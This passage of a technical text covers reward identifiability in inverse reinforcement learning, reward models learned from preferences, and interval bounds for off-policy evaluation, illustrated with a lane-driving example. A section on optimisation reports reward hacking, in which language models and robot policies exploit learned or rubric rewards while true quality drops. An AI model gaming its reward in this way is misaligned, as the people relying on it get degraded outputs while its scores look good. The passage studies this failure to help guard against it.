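leads to exactly the same policy as $r$. Each step subtracts the discounted number of the state it leads to, and the next step adds that number back. Over a whole run only the starting state's number remains, and no choice of action affects it.

In the lane example, let $\Phi$ be 5 at Edge and 0 elsewhere. B in Centre then earns $1-5\gamma$, and either action at Edge earns 5. A driver who goes to Edge and comes straight back earns a discounted total of $(1-5\gamma)+5\gamma=1$, the same as under the true reward. An observer could not tell which of the two rewards the driver had in mind, however long they watched the driver on this road.

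In Kang's model this is the only ambiguity, a result that Kang credits to the economists Magnac and Thesmar. If the analyst also knows the reward of one action in every state, the rest follow. Economists who study when a bus company replaces its engines, for example, take the price of a new engine as known. The calculation starts from how often the expert takes each action. If $a_0$ is the action with the known reward, then

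$$\ln\pi^E(a\mid s)-\ln\pi^E(a_0\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_0).$$

An action that the expert takes four times as often as $a_0$ is worth $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ more. The known reward then fixes the overall level of the values, and subtracting the value of what follows an action from the action's value gives its reward. The formula requires the expert to take every action with positive probability. If the expert never takes $a$, the logarithm of its probability is minus infinity, and the recordings do not show how much worse $a$ is.

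### When the transitions are also unknown

Expert-only data show the transitions only for the actions the expert took. Lazzati and colleagues therefore consider every transition model $p'$ that agrees with the true one on all the state-action pairs the data source can produce, and define two sets:

$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap}=\bigcap_{p'}\mathcal{R}_{p'},\qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cup}=\bigcup_{p'}\mathcal{R}_{p'}.$$

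A reward is in the *sub-feasible set* $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$ if it makes the expert optimal wherever the unrecorded actions lead, and in the *super-feasible set* $\mathcal{R}^{\cup}$ if it does so under at least one possible transition model. The true feasible set contains $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$ and is contained in $\mathcal{R}^{\cup}$, and all three are the same if the data cover every state and action.

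Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can learn a tighter pair of sets from the same data. As with the two worlds of the lane, the data are the same under every transition model $p'$, so a method outputs the same set each time. If it is guaranteed to output only rewards that fit, every reward in that set must fit under every $p'$ and therefore belong to $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$. Similarly, a method guaranteed never to discard a fitting reward must keep all of $\mathcal{R}^{\cup}$.

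With a finite sample, the transitions for the recorded actions are uncertain too, so the paper's algorithm, PIRLO, uses a wider range of transition models. Given a proposed reward, it reports that the reward fits, that it does not fit, or that the data are insufficient to tell. The first two answers are correct with high probability.

### Guaranteed rewards and cloning

Proposition 8.1 of the same paper concerns data from a deterministic expert alone. For any reward in the sub-feasible set, any state $s$ that the expert visits at step $h$ and any action $a$,

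$$r_h(s,\pi^E(s))\;\ge\;r_h(s,a).$$

A reward that is guaranteed to fit must therefore give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action. For example, the recordings never show where B leads from Centre, so it might lead back to Centre, as A does. In that environment, playing B once instead of A would change only the reward for that step. If B earned more than A, the expert's policy would not be optimal there, so the reward would not fit under every possible transition model.

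The true reward of the lane passes this test, since A and B both earn 1 in Centre. It is in the sub-feasible set because no step earns more than 1, and the expert earns 1 on every step. But the proposition excludes rewards that describe someone turning down something pleasant because of where it leads, as people often do. A driver might enjoy cutting a corner and still avoid it for fear of the ditch. A reward that describes this driver is immediately higher for cutting the corner than for staying in lane, so it can never be guaranteed to fit. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the restriction brings inverse reinforcement learning close to behaviour cloning and its limitations.

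Learning where one other action leads can lift the restriction. By Proposition 8.2, if the analyst knows the transition probabilities of one action the expert did not take, and they differ from those of the expert's action, then some reward in the sub-feasible set gives that action more immediate reward than the expert's. Suppose one extra recording shows that B in Centre leads to Edge. Consider a reward that gives 1 for A in Centre, 2 for B in Centre on every step except the last, 1 for B in Centre on the last step, and 0 at Edge and in Ditch. Whenever a driver earns 2, the next step earns 0, so the two steps together earn no more than two steps of A. The expert's total of 5 is therefore the highest possible, whatever happens after Edge. Without the extra recording, the analyst could not rule out that B leads back to Centre, in which case a driver who took B on the first four steps would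 earn 9.

The paper's test on driving data illustrates on a small scale how hard it is to guarantee anything beyond copying the expert. Lazzati and colleagues used recordings of ten people driving on a simulated three-lane highway. They reduced the recordings to 80 states and three actions, pooled all the drivers' data to estimate the transitions, and used PIRLO to check three hand-written rewards against each driver.

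| Proposed reward | Drivers it might fit | Drivers it is guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for the driver's own actions | 10 | 10 |
| Penalties for changing lane, for a car ahead and for a blocked right lane | 6 | 0 |
| The same penalties turned into rewards | 0 | 0 |

Only the reward for copying the driver had a guarantee. The data were still informative, because PIRLO ruled out the perverse reward for all ten drivers. The researchers had removed some recordings that conflicted with the method's assumptions. Without that step, even the copying reward would have lost its guarantee.

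### A reward of 5 at Edge

The super-feasible set can contain dangerous rewards. Suppose a candidate reward gives 1 for each step in Centre, 5 for each step at Edge and 0 in Ditch. The expert stays in Centre and earns 5 in five steps. The recordings don't rule out that B in Centre leads straight to Ditch. If it did, the car could never reach Edge, and staying in Centre would be the best policy. The candidate therefore belongs to the super-feasible set, and no amount of expert data can remove it.

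In the real lane, B leads to Edge. An agent that knows the road and maximises the candidate reward alternates between Centre and Edge, collecting 1, 5, 1, 5, 1 for a total of 13. Its true reward is 3, compared with the expert's 5. If the agent chooses the wrong action at Edge, it ends up in the ditch with a true reward of 1. Its candidate reward is 6, still more than it would get by staying in Centre.

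The candidate is not in the sub-feasible set, because B might lead to an Edge where the car can stay. Leaving Centre would then earn $1+4\times5=21$. If the reward at Edge stayed at 5, B in Centre would need a reward of −15 or lower to guarantee a fit. A designer who accepts only guaranteed rewards avoids this failure but stays close to cloning. One recorded step of B in Centre would also rule out the candidate. The analyst would then know that leaving Centre earns at least $1+5=6$, whatever happens after Edge, so the expert's 5 could not be optimal.

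### Degrees of fit

A feasible set treats a reward that narrowly fails in the same way as one that fails badly. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, give the example of someone who chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake is outside the feasible set, and so is a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, although the first describes the person far better. The paper replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much the expert loses under a proposed reward:

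$$\overline{\mathcal{C}}(r)=\max_{\pi}V_{r,p}(\pi)-V_{r,p}(\pi^E).$$

The two rewards in the example score 0.01 and 1, and any reward in the feasible set scores 0.

The measure also makes large problems easier. Suppose an expert makes one decision, choosing between actions A and B in a state drawn at random from $S$ states. Action A has the same unknown reward $\theta$ in every state, between −1 and 1, and action B has a reward of 0. If the expert plays A everywhere, any $\theta$ from 0 to 1 fits, but if it plays B in one state and A in the rest, only $\theta=0$ fits. A learner who wants the exact feasible set therefore has to check every state, even if it can ask the expert about any state it chooses. Lazzati and colleagues use this example to prove that the number of questions must grow with the number of states. Under the new measure, a single state where the expert plays B makes little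 difference, because a reward of $\theta=1$ then scores only $1/S$.

A graded measure does not fill in transitions missing from the data, and the paper shows that offline data require a version of the measure that accounts for them. In the lane example, the candidate reward with 5 at Edge scores 0 if B leads to Ditch, 8 in the real lane, and 16 if the car can stay at Edge. The recordings are consistent with all three scores.

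### Learning from preferences

Developers of language models often learn a reward from comparisons instead of demonstrations. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Usually the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

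If one response's reward is higher than another's by 1, people choose it 73 per cent of the time. As with expert behaviour, the data don't fully determine the reward, because adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the prompt and the two responses as a treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. Positivity then requires that every combination of a prompt and two responses has some chance of appearing in the data. No text dataset comes close to meeting this condition, because almost every possible response is missing. The paper assumes instead that a limited number of underlying features, such as topic, accuracy and length, determine the reward. This allows a weaker condition, *latent positivity*, which requires only that every combination of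 these features can occur. A reward model can then judge a new response from earlier responses with the same features.

The weaker condition can still fail. Complete answers tend to be long, so short, complete answers may be very rare. If people always prefer the complete answer, the data may not show whether they like completeness or length.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second and used it to label pairs of responses. They then trained reward models on different selections of pairs, varying the correlation between the two scores. The models received only the text and the labels. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on new pairs, where guessing would give 50.

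| Correlation in training | Test pairs with the same correlation | Test pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

Accuracy on familiar pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the problem. In the full dataset the correlation is 0.63. These are practical violations of positivity, as the paper acknowledges, because every combination of scores remained possible. Correlation doesn't explain the whole gap, since accuracy dropped by almost five points even when the training data had no correlation.

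A second experiment came close to a structural violation. It used comparisons in which some people judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In the original data, the first group had written ordinary requests and the second had written prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The researchers tested how well models could predict each group's judgements of the other group's prompts, using an existing set of synthetic labels as the answers. When each group's prompts were all of its own kind, three model designs got just under 55 per cent of these cases right. Accuracy rose as the researchers mixed the prompts. A design that discouraged the model from encoding which group had judged a response also helped when the prompts were partly mixed, but with no mixing it could not make up for the missing combinations.

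The same ambiguity can arise in robotics. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward for redness fits as well as a reward for size, and more comparisons of this kind do not help. The paper adds information missing from the choice itself by attaching a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", and trains the reward model to account for the choice through features that match the reason. Reward accuracy under changed conditions was up to 1.5 times that of the baseline methods.

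### What optimisation does to reward errors

A learned reward can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose a reward model for the lane is exact except at Edge, where it gives 5 instead of 0, and one in a thousand test steps is at Edge. Its average test error is then 0.005. With a horizon of 100, the policy that maximises this reward alternates between Centre and Edge. It scores 300 under the learned reward but 50 under the true reward, half of what the expert earns. Half of the policy's steps are at Edge, so the model's average error on those 100 steps is 2.5, which is 500 times its test error.

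The policy reached Edge because maximising an inferred reward favours overestimates, which are most likely to go uncorrected where there is little data. The same happens with estimated values in offline reinforcement learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward hacking in the same way. People label responses from one version of a model, and training then moves the model towards responses unlike the labelled ones, where the comparisons barely constrain the reward. The text also warns that a reward model with high accuracy on held-out comparisons can fail systematically on some kinds of prompt.

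*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks such a failure in a language model trained on medical questions and tested on a different medical benchmark. The reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. At first the rubric score and a separate measure of true quality rose together. True quality peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72 per cent. Rubrics can be wrong for reasons other than missing data, so this experiment is evidence about strong optimisation of any imperfect reward, not specifically one inferred from limited data. The paper notes that Gao and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with learned reward models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between learned and true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Retraining the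 reward model on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less.

Optimising a policy against a learned reward can cause problems even when the true score doesn't fall. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies that were optimised against learned visual rewards and whose success rate rose while one specific kind of failure became more common. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed that increase.

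### Penalising reward where data are thin

One remedy applies pessimism to the reward. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) first trains a model of the environment on the recorded steps, then alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy. The reward update raises the reward of state-action pairs in the expert data and lowers it for pairs that the current policy visits in the model. Other recorded pairs gain reward where the model seems reliable, and expert pairs lose their extra reward where it does not. The policy update then maximises the new reward inside the model. If the policy drives to Edge in the model, the next reward update lowers the reward for going there.

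The paper bounds the gap in average reward per step between the expert and the learned policy when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Three quantities add up to the bound:

- the model's average error on the steps the policy takes, multiplied by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$
- twice the distance between the policy's visits in the model and the recorded expert visits
- twice the distance between the recorded expert visits and the expert's true visitation distribution

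With $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier on the model's error is 198. The gap cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative once the average model error passes about 1 per cent. The bound still explains the design, because a policy can keep the first two quantities small by staying near the expert in states the model predicts well, while only more expert data can reduce the third.

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on simulated walking and running robots. The table shows average scores after training on 10,000 expert steps. IQ-Learn is an inverse method that doesn't use an environment model, and the last column gives scores for a simpler combination of reward learning with pessimistic offline reinforcement learning.

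| Task | Expert | CLARE | Cloning | IQ-Learn | Simple combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5010 | 4991 | 1666 | 2445 | 23 |
| Hopper | 3603 | 2605 | 1436 | 2854 | 35 |
| Ant | 5173 | 3940 | 1798 | 375 | 48 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10749 | 4975 | 242 | 3751 | 0 |

CLARE beat cloning on every task but matched the expert only on Walker2d. It can also use lower-quality recordings to widen its coverage, but replacing half of the expert steps with them lowered its score on all four tasks. The robots were doing the same tasks as the expert, so extra coverage may have helped less than extra expert steps.

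In the lane, this kind of penalty would keep an agent in Centre but, like pessimism about values, would give no guidance at Edge. Applying a penalty also requires a way to detect where data is thin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes one common approach for language models, which is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. This can fail in the way Fujimoto and colleagues found for value networks, which sometimes agreed on actions that no data supported.

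### Several experts or environments

The ambiguity is worst with one expert in one environment, and many applications have more than that. Each additional expert rules out reward functions under which that expert's behaviour would be too poor. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that this can work even if none of the experts is optimal. Their method requires a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible reward, and it keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all the limits.

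Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, and Kim and colleagues give a condition that guarantees the set shrinks. They scale each reward function so that its values add up to 1. Let $Z$ be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the new demonstrator's visits that fall outside them. The set shrinks if the limit on how far the new demonstrator may fall short of optimal is below $\alpha/Z$. The earlier demonstrators are optimal under a reward of $1/Z$ for every pair they visited and 0 for all others, so this reward was in the set before. The new demonstrator falls short by $\alpha/Z$ under it, which exceeds the limit, so the reward is removed. New demonstrators are therefore most useful if they are competent and visit pairs that the others did not.

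In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts. Each knew only one shortcut, so all of them were far from optimal. Under the inferred reward, the truly best policy fell short of the maximum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled data, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. The theory assumes known transitions and correct limits for each demonstrator, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. The version for large problems also checks its constraints only on recorded state-action pairs, so it still has the coverage problem.

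A second environment can separate rewards that look identical in the first. The altered reward from the start of this discussion subtracts $5\gamma$ for moving to Edge and adds 5 for each step there. On the original road, it leads to the same behaviour as the true reward. If the same driver uses a second road, where one action keeps the car at Edge, the behaviour shows which of the two rewards the driver has. With $\gamma=0.99$, a driver with the altered reward could get a return of about 491 by moving to Edge and staying, compared with 100 in Centre, while a driver with the true reward would stay in Centre. However, the analyst has to know that the car could have stayed at Edge, which a driver who never leaves Centre does not demonstrate.

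Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly concede, for preferences, that their positivity conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that data from several environments may identify the reward under weaker conditions. In the example of the red and blue boxes, a second set of comparisons in which the large box is blue would separate size from colour, provided that people want the same thing from the box in both sets.

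## Bounding outcomes where there are no data

Expert data often cannot determine the value of a new policy, but they can rule out some values. *Partial identification* means reporting every value that fits the data and a set of stated assumptions, instead of a single estimate. These values usually form an interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it does not shrink to a point as data accumulate. Once it reaches a certain width, only stronger assumptions or data from another source can narrow it further.

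### Covered and uncovered cases

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many stroke patients would recover if all of them received thrombolysis. According to the registry, nine in ten patients arrive within 24 hours, and 60 per cent of those patients would recover with the drug. No late arrival has ever received it. The early patients contribute 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to the overall recovery rate. The late arrivals contribute between 0, if none would recover, and 0.1, if all would. The overall rate is therefore between 54 and 64 per cent. A larger registry would make the 54 per cent figure more precise, but the ten-point gap would remain.

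Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value of any policy in this way. They consider single decisions, so the policy does not affect which states occur. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of state $s$, $\pi$ the proposed policy, $\beta$ the policy that collected the data and $r(s,a)$ the average reward. Then

$$V(\pi)=\underbrace{\sum_{\beta(a\mid s)>0}p(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)}_{V_1}+\underbrace{\sum_{\beta(a\mid s)=0}p(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)}_{V_2}.$$

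The covered part, $V_1$, can be estimated by ordinary methods such as inverse probability weighting. The uncovered part, $V_2$, depends on rewards that the data source never produces. If every reward lies between $\ell$ and $u$, and $\rho$ is the probability that the proposed policy takes an uncovered action, then

$$V_1+\ell\rho\;\le\;V(\pi)\;\le\;V_1+u\rho.$$

These are *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski, who published bounds of this kind in 1990. They require only a smallest and a largest possible outcome, which often follow from how the outcome is defined, as when a patient either recovers or does not. Their width is $(u-\ell)\rho$, which is zero for a policy that copies the expert. For a policy that never agrees with a deterministic expert, the bounds are $\ell$ and $u$, the same as they would be without any data.

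### Limits on how fast outcomes change

Manski bounds allow for the possibility that every patient treated at 25 hours dies, even if most patients treated at 23 hours recover. A doctor would probably rule this out. A *Lipschitz* assumption expresses that judgement as a limit, $L$, on how fast the average outcome of an action can change with the state:

$$|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|\le L\,d(s,s'),$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between two states. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients treated at 24 hours recover, and that the rate changes by at most two percentage points per hour. The rate at 25 hours is then between 58 and 62 per cent, and at 34 hours it is between 40 and 80. From 54 hours onwards it could be anything from 0 to 100, so the assumption no longer helps.

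Khan and colleagues turn such limits into bounds on a policy's value with a *linear program*, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. They treat each action separately. Every recorded case $i$, with state $s_i$, gets an unknown average reward $t_i$. For the lower bound, the program solves

$$\min_{t_1,\dots,t_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i\text{ uncovered}}\pi(a\mid s_i)\,t_i$$

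subject to $|t_i-t_j|\le L\,d(s_i,s_j)$ for every pair of cases, $\ell\le t_i\le u$, and $t_i=\hat r(s_i)$ for every covered case, where $\hat r$ is a model fitted to the recorded rewards. The upper bound replaces the minimum with a maximum.

Linear programs generally need a numerical solver, but this one has an explicit solution. Each uncovered case takes the lowest reward that the covered cases allow:

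$$t_i=\max\Big\{\ell,\;\max_{j\text{ covered}}\big[\hat r(s_j)-L\,d(s_i,s_j)\big]\Big\}.$$

The constraints between uncovered cases are redundant because, by the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For example, let $L=0.1$, and let a covered case have a fitted reward of 0.8. One uncovered case lies at distance 2 from it and another at distance 3, and the two uncovered cases are 4 apart. Their direct lower bounds are 0.6 and 0.5. Going through the nearer uncovered case would give the further one a bound of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is weaker than the 0.5 it already has. Computing the solution takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, while a general solver could need on the order of $n^5$. The shortcut fails under some extra assumptions, such as a requirement that the reward rise steadily with some measurement.

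The narrower interval is harder to estimate accurately because it depends on how well the model fits the covered cases. With five measurements per case, halving the typical error of a Lipschitz bound can take about 128 times as much data, compared with four times as much for a Manski bound.

### Interval widths in two studies

Khan and colleagues tested the method on real datasets, which they adapted so that they could check the answers. One contains 1,299 yeast records, each with eight measurements and one of four classes. An action was a guess at the class, and the reward was 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The proposed policy chose guesses at random with probabilities from a fitted model. The data-collecting policy did the same but never made a guess whose probability was below 5 per cent. The table gives the percentage of simulated datasets in which the interval contained the true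 value, to within 0.01.

| Slope limit | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 64.6 | 89.7 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 70.6 | 93.1 | 98.4 |
| None (Manski) | 75.0 | 95.6 | 99.2 |

With a limit of 1 or 2, most failures in the larger samples occurred because the linear program had no solution and so gave no interval. The fitted rewards already changed faster among the covered cases than the limit allowed. This kind of failure is useful because the analyst can see from it that the limit is too low.

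The comparison of interval widths used measurements reduced to yes-or-no values and a limit of 1. The average width was 0.0031 with 1,000 records and 0.0017 with 3,000. An earlier method, designed for choosing policies rather than evaluating them, gave intervals that were 58 and 43 per cent wider, respectively.

In the other study, Khan and colleagues used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, where each visitor had been shown a randomly chosen featured article. They considered a policy that shows any article to visitors who score above a cut-off on one feature, and shows the rest only articles from the more promising half. They kept the visits consistent with a cut-off of 0.5 and used them to estimate the click rate at lower cut-offs, which would show the less promising articles to more people.

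| Proposed cut-off | Visits with a gap in coverage | Reduction in width from Manski bounds, with a slope limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

Smoothness helps most when the cut-off is close to 0.5, because the uncovered visitors then resemble covered ones. Compared with the original random data, a fitted model used without bounds overestimated the click rate. As the cut-off fell, this error grew and the intervals widened. With larger slope limits, the intervals consistently overlapped the 95 per cent confidence interval from the random data.

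### A false limit in the lane

The lane example shows what happens when the slope limit is wrong. This case uses the policy that slips to B on 1 per cent of its steps in Centre, run in world 2 with a horizon of 100. We assume for now that the analyst knows the policy spends 63.4 steps in Centre, 0.6 at Edge and 36.0 in Ditch. We also assume that the reward depends only on the state, so the expert's recordings determine the reward for both actions in Centre.

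The covered part of the total is 63.4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the other 36.6 steps add between 0 and 36.6, so the Manski bounds are 63.4 and 100. The true total is 63.4, the lower bound, because the reward in Edge and Ditch is 0.

Now put Edge at distance 1 from Centre and Ditch at distance 2. With a slope limit of 0.4, the reward is at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 at Edge and at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in Ditch. The lower bound becomes

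$$63.4+0.6\times0.6+36.0\times0.2\approx71.0.$$

| Slope limit | Lowest reward at Edge | Lowest reward in Ditch | Interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | exactly 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 85.5 to 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 71.0 to 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 63.7 to 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 63.4 to 100 |

Every limit below 1 gives an interval that excludes the true total, and the narrowest interval in the table is the furthest from it. These limits are false because the actual reward falls from 1 to 0 between Centre and Edge, a slope of 1. A limit of 1 is true, but it gives the same interval as no limit.

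### Unknown visits and long horizons

In practice the analyst would not know which states the policy visits either. Once the policy has played B, every later state is unknown, and every later reward could be anything from 0 to 1. On average, 36.6 of the 100 steps come after the policy first plays B, so the interval is again 63.4 to 100.

The interval is no wider than before because world 2 is already the worst case. The missing knowledge matters much more in world 1, where the same policy spends 99.0 steps in Centre. An analyst who knew this could narrow the interval to between 99.0 and 100.

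For a slip rate of $\varepsilon$ and a horizon of $H$, the width without any knowledge of the visits is

$$H-\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^H}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about $\varepsilon H^2/2$ while slips are rare. At a slip rate of 1 per cent, the interval covers 4 per cent of the possible range for a run of 10 steps, 37 per cent for 100 steps and 75 per cent for 400. A gap in coverage that hardly matters for one decision can make the bounds useless for a long task.

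In *Bellman–Whitney Envelopes*, Saravanan and Salla extend the smooth interval to tasks with many steps. They limit how fast an action's value, which includes all later rewards, can change between states, and calculate the interval backwards from the last step. For a one-step task, the result is the same as the single-decision interval.

But values can change much faster than rewards. With $k$ steps left in world 2, playing A earns $k$ in Centre and nothing at Edge, so a valid slope limit for values must be at least $k$. In world 1, a car that plays A at Edge loses only one step, so a limit of 1 between these two states is enough. Anyone who chooses a limit of 1 is assuming that the car can recover.

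Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, bound a policy's value when the environment may have changed since the data were recorded. They let each transition probability differ from the original by up to a set factor, which suits a road that has become somewhat more slippery. But a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by any factor, so the method would not allow for ice that sends a car to Edge when the original road never did.

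### Improving a fixed rule

Bounds can also help to choose a policy. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, start from a known rule that always takes the same action for the same kind of case, as an eligibility rule for a government programme does. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of outcome models that fit the data and satisfy the assumptions. They choose the policy whose worst-case value is highest:

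$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{m\in\mathcal M}V(\pi,m).$$

This is a form of pessimism, but the smoothness assumption gives it more room to improve on the existing rule. Jin and colleagues reject any policy that takes an uncovered action for a recorded case. Ben-Michael and colleagues allow such an action if its worst plausible outcome is better than the known outcome of the existing rule.

The new policy $\hat\pi$ is on average at least as good as the existing rule $\pi_0$, provided that $\pi_0$ is among the candidates and the true model is in $\mathcal M$. The true value of $\hat\pi$ is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the worst-case value of $\pi_0$. The data determine the value of $\pi_0$, so its worst-case value equals its true value. With a finite sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and up to a sampling error.

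A safe rule can miss improvements. In one of the paper's numerical examples, action 1 is better in every state, but the existing rule takes it only in states numbered 10 or higher. The safe rule extends action 1 down to state 4 but no lower, because the bounds are too wide further from the data to establish that action 1 is better. Average welfare rises by 2.5 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent under the best possible rule.

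#### Pre-trial risk scores

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a risk assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, receive when deciding whether to release people awaiting trial. One part of the assessment adds up points for age, current charges and past convictions. It flags everyone with four or more points, and nobody with fewer, as at risk of committing a new violent crime. The data came from an experiment with 1,891 cases that randomly assigned whether the judge saw the assessment. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of showing a flag at four or more points and of showing no flag at lower totals.

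To bound the missing effects, they assumed that an effect changes gradually with the number of points. They set each slope limit to three times the largest difference between neighbouring estimates, which gave 0.047 per point for the absence of a flag and 1.3 for a flag. Since the effects can only range from −1 to 1, a limit of 1.3 rules out almost nothing. The data therefore provided some information about removing flags but almost none about adding them.

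The safe rule depends on how much worse a new violent crime is judged to be than a flag. At 1 to 11 times as bad, the rule raises the threshold from four points to six, which removes 95 per cent of the flags. At 11 times or more, it keeps the threshold at four. The case for raising the threshold rests largely on the harm assigned to the flag itself, since the effects remain uncertain. When the researchers changed the points for each risk factor and assigned the harm to the judge's use of cash bail instead of the flag, they found no safe improvement after allowing for sampling error. The guarantee also covers only the average outcome, so a rule that meets it could still make some groups worse off.

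#### Adding up separate effects

For the point weights, Ben-Michael and colleagues replaced smoothness with the assumption that the effects of different risk factors add up. Suppose an existing rule takes an action only for people with both of two risk factors. Without the action, 90 per cent of people with neither factor have a good outcome, as do 80 per cent with only the first and 70 per cent with only the second. If the effects add up, the rate without the action for people with both factors would be 80 + 70 − 90 = 60 per cent, even though nobody with both ever went without it.

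The assumption is powerful, but it rules out two factors having a worse effect together than the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers allowed pairs of factors in the risk assessment to interact, the data determined both outcomes, with and without a flag, in only 28 cases (1.5 per cent).

### Bounds from observed slopes

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, use the data to set the limits. They assume that the slopes outside the support are no more extreme than those inside it. Suppose an outcome $f$ depends on one measurement $x$, and its slope within the data ranges from $m_{\min}$ to $m_{\max}$. For any recorded point $x_0$ below $x$,

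$$f(x_0)+m_{\min}(x-x_0)\;\le\;f(x)\;\le\;f(x_0)+m_{\max}(x-x_0).$$

The method computes these limits from every recorded point and keeps the tightest. Versions that handle several measurements do the same in each direction, and other versions limit the curvature instead of the slope.

Assuming that the slope stays within the range seen in the data can give much narrower intervals than a Lipschitz limit, because it uses the direction of change. Suppose an outcome is 0.5 at the edge of the data and has always risen by between 0.1 and 0.2 per unit. Two units further on, it would lie between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas a Lipschitz limit of 0.2 would allow 0.1 to 0.9. If the slope is constant throughout the data, the upper and lower bounds are equal and the method continues the straight line.

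Pfister and Bühlmann also propose an *extrapolation score*, which is the width of the interval divided by the typical size of the random noise. A score above 1 means uncertainty from missing data may be larger than the noise. In their simulations, the score identified reliable predictions better than distance from the data did, because some distant points were easy to predict when the outcome did not change in that direction.

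They tested the bounds on two real datasets, predicting the age of abalone from shell measurements and the dry mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown. They divided each dataset into eight size ranges and predicted the outcomes in each range using data from the other seven. Standard intervals, designed to contain 80 per cent of outcomes, contained fewer than that in some of the held-out ranges. The adjusted intervals did not have this problem but were somewhat too wide.

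These results support the assumption for abalone and trees of the sizes in the data. Pfister and Bühlmann still call it "uncheckable" beyond the recorded range. For example, a driver who drifts slightly within the lane would record the same reward everywhere. Every observed slope would then be zero, so the method would predict a full reward in the ditch.

### Choosing the slope limit

The covered cases give a minimum for $L$. If the fitted reward changes by 0.3 between two covered cases that are 0.1 apart, $L$ must be at least 3. Khan and colleagues recommend a smooth model for this calculation, because a jagged one can turn noise into steep slopes. Tripling the largest observed difference adds a margin, but the factor of three is a convention. Ben-Michael and colleagues varied the multiplier and found that the relationship between costs and the recommended threshold changed little.

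Neither approach works in the lane. The expert visits only one state, so the largest observed difference is zero, and three times that difference is also zero. That limit produces the interval in the table that contains only 100.

Khan and colleagues suggest deciding what a policy must achieve and then finding the largest $L$ at which the bounds guarantee it, rather than committing to one value of $L$. In the Yahoo study, a site operator who required a click rate of at least 4.5 per cent could adopt the cut-off of 0.30 if they believed $L$ was no more than 0.5. In the lane example, if the visits are known, the bounds guarantee a total of 80 only if $L$ is at most about 0.275. Someone who knows the road can judge whether leaving the lane could do more harm than that value allows.

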